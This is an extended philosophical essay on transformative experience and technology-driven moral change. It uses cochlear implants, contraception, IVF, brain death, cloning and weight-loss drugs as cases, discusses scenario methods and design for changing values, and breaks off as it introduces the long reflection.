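Suppose a woman deaf from birth rates her present life at 8 and life after a failed operation at 5. She thinks the implant has an 80% chance of working. If *v* is the value to her of a life with hearing, the implant's expected value is 0.8*v* + 0.2 × 5, or 0.8*v* + 1. This is more than 8 only if *v* is more than 8.75.

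According to Paul, she can't find out whether it is. People normally value an outcome by imagining what it would be like to live through it, and someone who has never heard anything can't imagine hearing, however hard she thinks about it. Paul compares this to choosing between pineapple and durian, a pungent Asian fruit, when you have never tasted durian. You can't choose the taste you prefer, because you don't yet have a preference. A bad decision about an implant might matter much more than a bad choice of fruit.

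Hearing might also change what she cares about. She might come to love music, or prefer to spend her evenings with people who talk. Paul defines a transformative experience as one that is both epistemically transformative, meaning it teaches a person something they could not have known without it, and personally transformative, meaning it changes their core preferences.

The change in her preferences would be a problem even if she knew exactly how happy the implant would make her. Paul imagines someone who is contentedly childless and learns from flawless research that parents come to value their lives far more than they did before. If this person has a child for that reason, they give up their current self for one whose values they don't share. Paul thinks that being rational in this way can alienate people from themselves.

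### Choosing whether to find out

Paul proposes her own solution in *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her 2014 book. She suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become, instead of trying to estimate how good the new life would be. A Deaf woman could have the implant because she wants to know what hearing is like, whether it turns out well or badly. She could just as rationally refuse because she doesn't want to find out.

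Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reports that few philosophers accepted Paul's proposal. If the unknown quality of the experience can outweigh everything the person choosing does know, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what kind of value discovery has. If the value lies in what the discovery feels like, the person can't know that beforehand either. If it doesn't, Paul needs to explain why it can settle the choice when other reasons, such as being able to use a telephone, can't. The proposal also doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative options.

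Another, more ordinary objection is that curiosity, though a good reason to try durian, seems a weak reason to have surgery that may destroy one's remaining hearing, unless one also has reason to expect a good result.

### Are testimony and data enough?

Many critics think the woman can reasonably estimate *v* from other people's experiences. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives a good experience to everyone who looks inside, though nobody can describe it. It would be rational to look. Similarly, data on the well-being of implant recipients could show whether hearing is likely to be worth more than 8.75 to her, without conveying what hearing is like. On this view, she is just very uncertain, and decision theory already deals with uncertainty.

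The data have to come from people like her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Sarah Moss argues that a statistic about a group doesn't tell you your own chances if you may belong to an exceptional part of it. In 2000, for example, the National Association of the Deaf warned that good results in people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak could not be generalized to those deaf from an early age.

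Paul accepts that people should use such evidence. But in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul 2019), she says that other people can tell you only what an experience was like for them, while the choice is about what it will be like for you. She also thinks that an authentic choice has to come from one's own view of the future, and that someone who simply follows the statistics lets strangers' reactions determine what kind of life to lead.

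This seems too demanding. The woman can learn much of what she needs to know without experiencing sound, including how well adults deaf from birth usually understand speech through an implant, how much training they need, and whether they keep their Deaf friends. She can judge those facts by her own values, so using them is hardly inauthentic. Paul is right that some uncertainty will remain, and it is probably greater for a new sense than for parenthood, since most people have at least looked after a child. But it isn't obviously different in kind from the uncertainty in other major decisions. Paul's point about changing preferences is harder to answer, because more data would not tell the woman whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she might have after the implant.

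### Weighing present values against future ones

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) suggests that a person facing a choice that could change her values should think of herself as a group of selves with different values, and combine their ratings in a weighted average.

Suppose the woman now rates life with the implant at 4 and life without it at 8. She has good evidence that if she gets the implant, her later self will rate that life at 9. Let *w* be the weight she gives to her present values, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her later ones. The implant then scores

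4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*.

If she declines, her values stay as they are, so life without the implant scores 8 whatever *w* is. Life with the implant scores 9 − 5*w*, which is higher only if *w* is below 0.2.

| Weight on present values (*w*) | Implant | No implant | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | No implant |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 | No implant |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 8 | Implant |
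| 0 | 9 | 8 | Implant |

The table already includes all the evidence about how she will feel, but two people who agree on every number in it can still disagree about the operation because they choose a different *w*.

### Who sets the weight?

One might weight her old and new values by the number of years she holds each. If the woman is 30, expects to live to 80 and treats every year equally, her old values get 30/80 of the weight, or 0.375, and she should decline the implant. If she starts counting at 18, they get 12/62, or about 0.19, and she should have it, though only just. If she counts only future years, she should clearly have it. Each method sounds fair, and arithmetic alone can't decide between them.

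Some philosophers would give present values nearly all the weight. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He wouldn't want his richer self's values to count. But if people always deferred to their present values, a teenager who despises middle age would have no reason to save for it.

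Giving present values no weight at all is worse, because a drug that made someone delighted to count blades of grass all day would then be an excellent choice if the delight was strong enough.

Pettigrew leaves people much freedom in choosing the weights, which is sensible but brings back the original difficulty. If the woman uses her present values to choose *w*, she will probably pick a high weight, whereas her later self would have picked a low one.

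Paul raised two further objections in 2022. She thinks that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people, when the woman wants to know what will happen to *her*. She also doubts that ratings made with different values are comparable. In the example, if the later self rates everything one point higher, her 9 is only an 8 on the present scale. The implant then scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which is never more than 8, and the case for it disappears. Pettigrew has a method for matching the two scales, but here it would have to be accurate to within one point.

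The formula helps parents even less. A baby has no settled values to put into it, so parents can only compare the ratings their child would give as an adult who hears with an implant and as a Deaf adult who signs, and both ratings may well be 9.

### Working toward a value

Agnes Callard, whom Villiger lists among the critics of Paul's proposal, questions the picture of a single momentous choice. In *Aspiration* (2018) she describes how people gradually acquire values they don't yet have. A student in a music class may not love classical music yet, but suspects there is something in it worth loving. She listens, practises and relies on her teacher's judgment, knowing that her present reasons for listening are incomplete. Over time she comes to see the music's value for herself.

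This fits an adult with an implant quite well. The operation takes hours, but learning to use the sound takes months or years, and she can stop wearing the device if the effort starts to seem pointless. It also fits a hearing parent who begins to learn sign language out of duty and comes to love it. At each stage the person has some idea of what they are working toward, so their new values develop from a partial understanding they already had.

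Callard's account explains how a change of values can be the person's own doing. It doesn't explain which values are worth working toward, since people can put the same patient effort into joining a cult. A baby can't aspire to anything, so the account helps the parents only with their own values.

### Policies that create their own supporters

Governments and hospitals often steer people's choices without removing any options, as with opt-out organ donation. Economists call this nudging. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea, has defended nudges that make people better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* explains a worry that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test in 2019. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed the values they use to judge it.

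Suppose a hospital automatically books the parents of every deaf baby an appointment with an implant surgeon. Many choose the implant, spend years on speech training, come to care a great deal about speech, and thank the hospital. Another hospital books parents a sign language class and a visit to a Deaf family, and those parents are grateful too. Both policies pass Sunstein's test, so the test can't show which is better. Pettigrew would judge nudges by combining people's earlier and later values, but the hospital would then have to choose *w* for the parents. A society faces the same problem when it decides whether to adopt a technology that will alter its members' values.

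### When later approval is evidence

Most people would still think it relevant that someone is glad to have had an implant, and they would be right. Approval is evidence that a choice was good to the extent that it is more likely after a good choice than after a bad one. Suppose you think the implant has an even chance of being good for people like the woman in the example. If 90% of them would approve after a good result and 30% after a bad one, hearing that one of them approves should raise your confidence from 50% to 75%. If 90% would approve in either case, your confidence should stay at 50%.

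People tend to approve of what they have. In a discussion after Paul's 2014 talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett pointed to evidence that we come to prefer the things we choose, and wondered whether the effect is stronger when people can't know beforehand what they are choosing. If the woman would be just as glad to have declined the operation, then being glad she had it is no reason to choose it, though it does suggest that she has little to fear from either choice.

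Approval can also be an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to what was available. *Transformative Experiences* gives the example of someone who falls into sudden poverty and develops new preferences that make sense in that situation, though it would have been better never to become poor. Hearing people often explain Deaf people's contentment this way. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf said that deaf adults offered an implant overwhelmingly declined it, and a sceptic could say that they had merely adapted to deafness.

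But the same suspicion applies to people with implants and to hearing people, since they have also adjusted to hearing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive just because they are disabled, because this assumes in advance that their lives are worse. The association's more conciliatory statement of 2000 is similarly ambiguous. Its members may have learned that implants do children more good than they had expected, or they may have adjusted to a technology they could no longer stop.

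A person's approval of a choice is better evidence if others in the same position came to regret it, because their regret shows that the experience doesn't produce approval automatically. It is also better evidence if the person's reasons would have made sense to them beforehand. A woman who says she can now hear her daughter call from another room is describing something her earlier self could have wanted. If she says only that she now sees how empty her Deaf life was, her earlier self would have good reason to distrust her. Contraception raised the same problem, because later generations approved of the new sexual norms by standards the pill had helped to form.

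People's choices about implants are also better evidence of what is good for them when they could have lived the other way. A teenager with an implant who never learned to sign can't easily join the Deaf community, so wearing the device every day is weak evidence that she prefers hearing. A teenager who signs and speaks fluently and has friends in both groups can take it off without losing everyone she talks to, so her choice to keep wearing it or stop is much stronger evidence.

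## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases differ in what the technology changed, how long people argued about it before using it, and how many still object. The table compares the cases and lists, for each, one thing people got right in the early debate and one thing they got wrong.

| Case | Main mechanism | Argument before use | Right about | Wrong about | Speed of change | Remaining dissent |
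|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia in childbirth | New option | Very little | Some patients would die | Labour needs pain | 10–15 years | Almost none |
| Contraception | Lower cost of sex | Decades | Sexual norms would loosen | Abortions would fall | About two generations | Catholic Church, many evangelicals |
| Organ transplantation | New option, seen as a gift | About ten years | Donors can live well with one kidney | Offers to strangers suggest mental illness | Ten years for relatives, decades for strangers | Payment, presumed consent |
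| Brain death | New concept | Little | Doctors may stop a ventilator without killing | Medicine alone can define death | 12 years to a US model law, 29 to Japan's law | Some families, doctors and philosophers |
| IVF | New option and new family ties | Nine years | Surrogacy, embryo selection | Gross deformities | About ten years | Catholic Church, critics of embryo destruction |
| Social media | Who sees what | Little about the sites themselves | Devices would expose private life | Publishing ends the claim to privacy | A few years for habits, unclear for values | Widespread |
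| Human cloning and gene editing | None yet for cloning | Decades | Cloning people is unsafe so far | People would get used to cloning | Almost no change on cloning | About one in ten accept cloning, opinion on editing is split |
| Gas and blinding lasers | New injuries, judged by an old rule | Brief for gas, nine years for lasers | Armies could soon have lasers | The 1899 gas ban would hardly matter | Gas ban ten years after first major use, laser ban before use | Few defend gas, some still use it |
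| Cochlear implants | New option for parents | Little, and without Deaf groups | Early evidence for children was weak | Deaf children would gain little language | About ten years | Correcting deafness, teaching sign |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because some describe doctors' opinions and others describe laws or polls.

### Three kinds of failed foresight

Critics of IVF who expected grossly deformed children were wrong about a fact, as millions of healthy births have shown.

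Critics of contraception were right about the facts. Paul VI expected sexual norms to loosen, and they did, but many people who grew up later were glad of the change.

With brain death, people lacked the concept they needed. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who described comatose patients in 1955 and said "we had no language to describe them or rate them or anything". After Pius XII spoke about ventilators in 1957, one American newspaper reported that doctors could do everything possible to keep a patient alive, and another reported that they could withdraw artificial treatment. If someone in 1940 had been asked whether surgeons should take beating hearts from the dead, they would probably have thought the question made no sense.

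### Why some rejections last

People still reject human cloning and, for the most part, the banned weapons. Five conditions might explain why these cases turned out differently from the others.

The most obvious difference between the cases is private demand. Women in labour asked for chloroform, and infertile couples wanted IVF, but hardly anyone wants a clone. Demand isn't enough to make a practice accepted, though. Many patients would buy a kidney and many poor people would sell one, yet the American ban on sales has lasted since 1984.

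A new practice also gains acceptance more easily when the public can see who benefits. With IVF, people could see Louise Brown and her parents. A kidney sale also has an obvious beneficiary, but the seller may be poor and desperate, so opponents can point to someone too.

Good substitutes make a practice easier to reject. Hopster and colleagues cite the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that wage labour helped the campaign against slavery because it was an available alternative that would not leave people much worse off. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use bullets, and most couples who might want cloning can use donated eggs or sperm. But the substitute has to satisfy the same desire. Vegetarian food has always been available, but many people still eat meat because they prefer the taste. Deaf children could learn to sign before cochlear implants existed, but many hearing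 parents wanted a child who could talk with them in the parents' own language.

Proven safety matters less than one might expect to whether people adopt or approve of a technology. Doctors used chloroform for decades knowing that it killed some patients, and Edwards and Steptoe went ahead with IVF before anyone had produced a monkey by IVF. Most Americans still disapprove of cloning animals, although regulators have found meat and milk from clones safe. Human cloning may be an exception, since nobody can yet show the public a healthy cloned child.

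Enforcement doesn't explain much either. Governments can watch a few armies more easily than millions of bedrooms, which may be one reason bans on contraceptives failed. But the ban on blinding lasers has apparently held without inspectors, while governments have repeatedly broken the ban on chemical weapons despite inspections. The difference may be that Assad's forces had a use for gas, whereas armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers.

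In these cases, strong private demand for something that no substitute provides seems to predict acceptance best. American restraint with gas in the Pacific fits this pattern poorly. Several other explanations would fit about as well, because there are only two lasting rejections and five possible conditions.

### What an explanation has to include

Even when values change after a technology arrives, the technology may not have caused the change. Following the sociologist Raymond Boudon, van de Poel sets three requirements for an explanation:

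1. It should explain a particular change, such as the change in Dutch sexual morality after the pill, because no general law governs how values change.
2. It should work through the actions of individual people. A pill can't act, but it can alter the situation in which people act.
3. It should make those actions understandable as responses to the situation as the people in it saw it.

His own example is the pill in the Netherlands, where it arrived in about 1963. Strict sexual morality was still the public norm, but private values had already begun to shift. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was so reliable that this concern became a reason to prescribe it. It was also less embarrassing than a condom, because women could take it for medical reasons and not only when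 they were about to have sex. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. Most of these women and doctors probably did not intend to overturn sexual morality, but together they helped to do so.

The pill had little effect on the Dutch abortion rate. One explanation is that people came to think of pregnancy as something to plan. Fewer women became pregnant by accident, but those who did were less willing to continue the pregnancy.

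A public norm can also collapse without many people changing their private views. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes groups in which nearly everyone dislikes a norm but follows it because they think the others support it. If the old Dutch norm persisted partly for this reason, the pill could have weakened it by showing people how many others already disagreed with it.

This account of the pill is plausible, and it explains why condoms, which people had used for centuries, didn't have the same effect. But it doesn't show how much Dutch morality would have changed without the pill. That requires a comparison with people who didn't get the pill, or got it at a different time.

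### The plough as stronger evidence

The best evidence of this kind concerns the plough, a much older technology. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the economist Ester Boserup's theory that farming with ploughs led people to believe that women belong at home. They estimated what share of each country's population had ancestors who used the plough, and compared this with women's position there today.

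Women's participation in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in one where nobody's had, with income and several historical differences held constant. Average participation across countries was 51%.

Countries differ in many other ways, so another analysis used censuses from eight countries to compare women from different ethnic groups living in the same district. The gap in women's work between groups with and without a plough heritage shrank to 4 points. A separate survey, which recorded only where people lived, showed no difference in women's work within countries, but people in districts with a plough heritage were still more likely to agree that men make better political leaders.

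Another problem is that societies that already kept women at home might have been more willing to adopt the plough. Alesina and his co-authors addressed this by using the soil and climate where each group's ancestors lived. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers have to prepare large areas quickly, but all these crops give similar yields and are used for similar foods. A group's beliefs about women can't have determined which of these crops its land suited, so the researchers used this difference to isolate the part of plough use that came from geography. That part also predicted less equal gender roles. The method would give misleading results if land suited to wheat affected gender roles other than through the plough. The researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for rainfall, temperature, slope and soil depth.

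Finally, the study looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. They grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets, but those whose families came from plough cultures had less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. This suggests that families passed on the beliefs themselves.

Later work mostly supports the comparison between countries. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, used more flexible statistical methods and found a larger effect. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found no effect on men's participation in the labour force, so the plough doesn't seem to have lowered employment in general. But the original result for immigrants' children became much less precise when Vu allowed for the possibility that some cultures hold on to their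 traditions more firmly than others.

Alesina and his co-authors call the plough's effect "economically meaningful", while Hopster and colleagues call it relatively small. Both descriptions are fair. A 12-point gap in women's participation affects millions of women, but plough use accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change than the plough's whole estimated effect.

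None of the nine cases has evidence this strong about values. The closest is the research on when American states gave young women access to the pill, but it measured marriages, births and careers, and economists still dispute those dates.

### Groups that change differently

In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, the philosopher Philip Nickel objects to what he calls the Simple Change Model, in which a whole society moves from one set of values to another. He thinks it leaves out at least two other patterns.

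In the first, which he calls emergent change, people acquire new values without giving up old ones. His example is a teenager in 1990s California who discovers the internet and comes to value anonymity and open access. The teenager had no earlier views about life online to abandon, and may keep different values at home. Conflict appears only later, when the online values spread to other parts of life.

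In differential change, groups start from different values and move in different directions. Black Americans' experience of birth control is one example, and they also disagreed among themselves. Black women who wanted contraception had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

Groups can also differ in how much a technology unsettles them, which Nickel and colleagues call differential disruption. In their account, people are morally disrupted when they no longer know which values apply, or how. People were indignant when carmakers used software to cheat on emissions tests, but this wasn't moral disruption, because they had no doubt that the cheating was wrong. By contrast, when home pregnancy tests appeared in the 1970s, many couples welcomed them, while doctors worried about losing authority and about women misreading the results.

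People who must decide whether to use a technology tend to be the most uncertain, while those further from the decision can take a fixed position. Cochlear implants fit this pattern fairly well. Hearing parents had to decide urgently for their child while knowing little about deafness. Deaf adults could refuse the device for themselves, but they had reason to fear for their community's future if most deaf children received it.

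Nickel admits that his categories still need empirical testing. Even untested, they are a reason to be careful with national averages, which can hide two groups moving in opposite directions.

### Changed minds or new generations

A society's values can change because individuals change their minds or because younger people replace older ones. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thinks people form their values mostly before adulthood, so large changes happen only with new generations. But van de Poel also cites studies in which adults' values changed after migration, education or a financial crisis.

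Neither view includes a measurement of how much each process contributed in the nine cases, but we can estimate roughly how much replacement could explain. If people spend about 60 years as adults, one sixtieth of the adult population turns over each year, and two thirds turns over in 40 years. American approval of premarital sex rose by 26 points over about that long. Replacement alone could account for the whole rise if new generations were about 39 points more approving than the people they replaced, though some people surely changed their minds as well.

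Obstetricians accepted anesthesia much faster. The opposition lasted 10 to 15 years, and if a doctor practises for 40 years, only 25% to 38% of the profession would have retired in that time. Leading doctors were older and would have left sooner, but many must have changed their minds, as Ramsbotham did.

Opinion on animal cloning also moved too quickly for generational replacement to be the likely cause. Approval fell by 13 points between 2018 and 2026, a period in which only about 13% of adults would have been replaced. Replacement alone could explain the fall only if nearly everyone who died had approved of animal cloning and nearly everyone who came of age disapproved. Some adults almost certainly turned against it, though sampling error may exaggerate the drop.

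### A literature about winners

Philosophers who study technomoral change mostly write about technologies that succeeded. Hopster and colleagues say they chose cases in which technology seemed, at first sight, to have played a noteworthy role. Nickel and colleagues chose theirs partly because other philosophers had already discussed them, and they admit that their cases cover a narrow range of periods and subjects.

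Writing about accepted technologies more often than rejected ones can badly distort the picture of how often moral objections fail. Suppose 100 technologies meet moral objections and society eventually accepts 30 of them. If scholars write about 20 of the accepted ones and 2 of the rejected ones, a reader will find that the objectors lost in 91% of the published cases, when they lost in 30% of all cases. The nine cases here have the same bias, since people widely use the technology in seven of them.

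The selection also affects claims about cause, because someone who studies only technologies that came before a moral change can't tell how often technologies spread without changing values. A fairer study would start with every technology that people objected to on moral grounds in, say, 1970, and trace what happened to each, including those now forgotten.

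## Predicting a technology's moral effects before its release

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Collingridge did not expect forecasts to improve much. He advised governments to prefer technologies whose faults they could notice quickly and correct cheaply.

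As with the pill, a technology can change the standards people use to judge it, so even a perfect forecast would not settle whether it is good. Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*, describes two opposite mistakes. One is moral presentism, in which people judge an imagined future entirely by today's morality and so rule out that our children will have learned something. In moral futurism, people defer to the morality of the future, which rules out that we see some things more clearly than our children will.

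### Hard and soft impacts

Swierstra calls an impact "hard" if people can measure it, nearly everyone agrees that it is a harm, and the technology directly causes it, as with the blood clots that the pill can cause. The pill's effect on sexual morality was a soft impact. People disagreed about whether looser norms were a harm, and the norms changed partly because of what couples chose to do with the pill. Many impacts fall in between. For example, scientists may be able to calculate how far a genetically modified plant will spread but disagree about whether its spread is a problem.

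Regulators handle hard impacts better because people already agree on the moral question. Nobody wants a blood clot, so an agency only has to find out how often a drug causes one and how serious it is. It can then weigh the risk against the benefits and hold the manufacturer responsible. Regulators still make mistakes, as the US Food and Drug Administration did at first when it assessed the pill's risk of blood clots, but they can correct these mistakes with better data.

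The agency could not have determined how much chastity mattered by collecting more data. Liberal governments usually leave such questions to individuals, on the principle that the state should step in only to prevent harm. Swierstra thinks this approach no longer works for technologies that affect everyone's daily life. Someone who dislikes what the internet has done to work or friendship can hardly avoid those changes alone.

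He also thinks the line between hard and soft impacts isn't neutral. Officials and engineers draw it largely to mark which impacts they are willing to take responsibility for, and it shifts over time. People once treated doing something "unnatural" as an obvious harm and hardly noticed if a product was unsustainable. Engineers and policymakers now do roughly the reverse. So in thirty years, regulators may have to measure and control an impact they now dismiss as a matter of taste.

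### Writing a technomoral scenario

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the interaction between technology and morality*, developed a way to explore soft impacts by writing stories about the future. Roughly, the writer goes through four steps:

1. Describe the morality that now governs a practice, including how it developed and where people already disagree.
2. Introduce the new technology, and ask which accepted rules or habits it would make harder to follow or to justify.
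3. Work out what supporters and opponents would say, and how each side would answer the other.
4. Decide how the dispute could plausibly end, treat the result as the new morality, and return to step 2 with the next technical development.

They applied the method to nanotechnology in medicine and the rules for experiments on people. *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (2010) presents another scenario, which starts from the history of population screening. In it, genetic testing increasingly becomes a private decision, which strengthens people's belief in self-determination.

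4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticizes most scenarios about technology for leaving out disputes and for treating moral beliefs as if technology could not affect them.

Writers can predict the arguments in step 3 because people tend to make the same arguments about each new technology. Supporters say that nobody can stop progress, or that trains and vaccinations once shocked people too. Opponents say that the technology goes against God's will. *Exploring techno-moral change* (Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink, 2009) calls these recurring arguments the "grammar" of ethical debates about emerging technologies.

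Describing current morality can be difficult. When Swierstra asks his students to write down the norms they follow in his class, they mention rules that people often break, such as arriving on time and switching off their phones. They leave out many others that they follow without noticing. A writer may therefore discover some of a practice's norms only by imagining a technology that would disrupt them.

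### The obesity pill

In *Obesity in 2020*, Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) wrote three scenarios about how genetic research might change attitudes to body weight. They started from three competing views at the time: that obese people are responsible for their own weight, that food companies and the rest of their surroundings are responsible, and that obesity is a bodily disorder for doctors to treat. The scenarios differed mainly in whether research would produce a drug or only better prevention.

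In the drug scenario, the government first subsidizes the drug for a small group of patients who can't lose weight by changing their behaviour. Other people soon start buying it online, as they had with Prozac and Ritalin. The government lets them, because they pay for it themselves and harm nobody. The drug weakens the two other views of obesity. If a pill keeps people slim, overeating no longer looks like a sin, and there is less reason to restrict fast food or make people climb stairs. By 2020 many people celebrate having fun without being punished for it and regard exercise as a waste of time, and obesity is becoming a sign of poverty.

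Conservatives object that a healthy weight counts only if it reflects a strong character, and compare the pill to a copy of Rembrandt's *Night Watch* on the lid of a tin. Critics on the left call the pill a technological fix that treats symptoms and makes people dependent on drug companies. The narrator, who speaks for the winning side, makes fun of both groups.

The other two stories have no drug. In one, people learn their risks from genetic tests, and society becomes unwilling to pay for those who ignore the advice. In the other, similar knowledge helps shift blame to food companies and advertisers, and stickers in lifts ask passengers whether they are too ill to use the stairs. The science is much the same in both stories but the politics differ, so the facts about genes don't determine who gets blamed in them.

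### Comparing the story with what happened

Now that 2020 has passed and effective weight-loss drugs exist, Swierstra and Keulartz's scenarios can be compared with what happened, although they did not claim to predict the future. This comparison is rough, because it isn't clear that anyone has systematically checked a technomoral scenario against later events.

Some of the story came true. Semaglutide went on sale as Ozempic, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, and many people then took it to lose weight. American regulators approved a higher dose for that purpose in 2021. Critics have raised familiar objections too. Some call the drug the easy way out, and others worry that it will distract from making society healthier.

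The scenario was less accurate about which side would win. *Even with diet and exercise, Ozempic use reduces perceived effort and praiseworthiness* (Bachmakova, Buyukbabani and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,041 Americans read about a fictional person who had lost 50 pounds through diet and exercise, Ozempic, or both. Participants thought the person deserved the most praise for diet and exercise alone, less for combining them with Ozempic, and the least for Ozempic alone. They were also less inclined to think that an Ozempic user's values had changed.

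These participants sound more like the scenario's conservatives than its narrator. But the study measured praise for losing weight, not blame for being fat, and people could stop condemning obesity while still admiring effort. The imagined drug also let people eat without gaining weight, whereas semaglutide reduces their appetite, so it could hardly have the same effect on attitudes to pleasure. The correct guesses are also weak evidence for the method. People judge weight-loss surgery in much the same way, so a writer could have foreseen the objections without it.

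Critics of IVF in the 1970s foresaw surrogacy and embryo selection but were too pessimistic about the health of children conceived through it. They made these predictions in arguments rather than scenarios. A less ambitious approach than writing scenarios is to study people's reactions while a device is still new, as Kudina and Verbeek did with Google Glass.

### Which changes to prepare for

The philosopher John Danaher has proposed mapping the sets of values that a society might come to hold. For example, one could sort possible societies by how much they value equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. He admits that the full map would be far too big, since it would include even a society that values only the pleasure of scratching one's knees.

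Hopster's *Future value change* (2022) suggests considering only "realistic possibilities". To count as realistic, a change in values must be consistent with what we know and also have something in its favour, such as a historical precedent or a mechanism that could bring it about. Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on the goods that philosophers already recognize. People began to treat sustainability as a value in its own right only in the late twentieth century, so a list of recognized goods made before then would have missed it.

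There may still be too many realistic possibilities to plan for. Hopster borrows a solution from climate research. The UN's climate panel judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic's Gulf Stream system would collapse this century, but a collapse would do so much damage that governments should consider it anyway. Hopster similarly advises designers to ask first which changes in values would make their design harmful, and then whether any of those changes is realistic. They needn't work out which change is most likely.

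Asking what could make a technology dangerous might have revealed the risk in Dutch population registers. In the 1930s the registers recorded each resident's religion, which seemed harmless to most people. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used them to find Jews. A forecast of Dutch values would probably have missed this danger, because it came from a change of rulers rather than a change in those values. But anyone considering how the registers could be misused could have looked to neighboring Germany, where the Nazis took power in 1933.

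A weakness of Hopster's approach is that designers have to use their present values to decide which changes would be harmful. The Anglican bishops of 1930 would have counted the acceptance of premarital sex among the dangers, though many people now think it was an improvement.

### Designs that people can change later

Some engineers practise value-sensitive design, in which they identify the values at stake early and build them into the product. Van de Poel and Kudina think such methods should also allow for values to change. They follow John Dewey in treating existing values as hypotheses, which people may revise when they face something new. Dewey thought people could feel uneasy about a situation before they knew what the problem was. If so, asking future users what they value won't tell designers everything they need to know.

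In *Design for Value Change* (2021), van de Poel recommends designs that are adaptable, flexible or robust. People can alter an adaptable design after its release, as Apple did when it updated its phones to make apps ask permission for tracking. People can use a flexible design in different ways without altering it. For example, someone with a cochlear implant can take off the outer part among friends who sign. A robust design stays acceptable even if values change. A camera that never stored pictures of strangers would threaten their privacy less, even if their views on privacy later changed.

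This is close to Collingridge's own advice, since it tries to make late corrections easier rather than early forecasts better. But whoever can alter a design can also make it worse. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook did so with its new privacy settings in 2009. Designers therefore also have to decide who can make changes.

### Speculation, inevitability and approval

Critics of "speculative ethics" complain that ethicists discuss far-fetched technologies as if they already existed. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

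Arnaldi (2018), in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, explains that scenarios are not forecasts, but that their writers restrain their imagination by drawing on past controversies and on how quickly different parts of morality tend to change. Swierstra adds that scientists and companies also tell stories about the future, to win money and political support. It would be odd to take only their stories seriously. These points justify using scenarios to widen people's imagination, but not basing a ban or an approval on any one of them.

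Another worry is that stories in which everyone comes to accept a technology make resistance look pointless. The motto of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair was "Science Finds – Industry Applies – Man Conforms". Swierstra rejects this view because people may respond to a technology by reaffirming an old norm. He suggests, for instance, that chastity could become a truly moral virtue, not just a prudent one, only after contraception removed the fear of pregnancy.

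Writing several scenarios with different endings also helps. But in all three obesity scenarios, people make wide use of the new genetics. People have rejected human cloning and governments have banned blinding lasers, so a fair set of scenarios should include one in which society rejects the technology.

Finally, predicting that people will approve of a technology doesn't show that they will be right to approve of it. Otherwise a government could justify almost anything by predicting that its citizens would get used to it. Boenink and her co-authors agree, and Arnaldi quotes their warning that describing a possible moral change is different from evaluating it. This distinction answers the objection, but it doesn't tell readers of a scenario what they should do.

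Swierstra thinks people can learn from an imagined morality without deferring to it, much as they can learn from a foreign culture or a work of art that challenges their assumptions. He compares living with technology to raising a teenager, where parents keep renegotiating the rules and rarely settle anything with a single yes or no. This approach seems sensible for social media, whose rules a company or government can revise every year. It is much less useful for heritable gene editing, because nobody can renegotiate the decision to create the first edited child once that child has been born.

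## Whether values can be settled before transformative technologies arrive

Creating an edited child would at first affect only one family, but settling other star systems or redesigning human biology could affect everyone who lives afterwards. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity should spend a very long time working out what is valuable before taking such far-reaching steps. They call this period the long reflection.

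### Safety, then thought, then action

The main reason for the proposal is that people have often been confidently wrong about morality. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) sees a clear decline in persecution over the centuries but thinks even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, with the treatment of animals in the meat industry one of the remaining injustices. In interviews quoted in MichaelA's (2020) *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. MacAskill thinks people today probably make mistakes just as deep.

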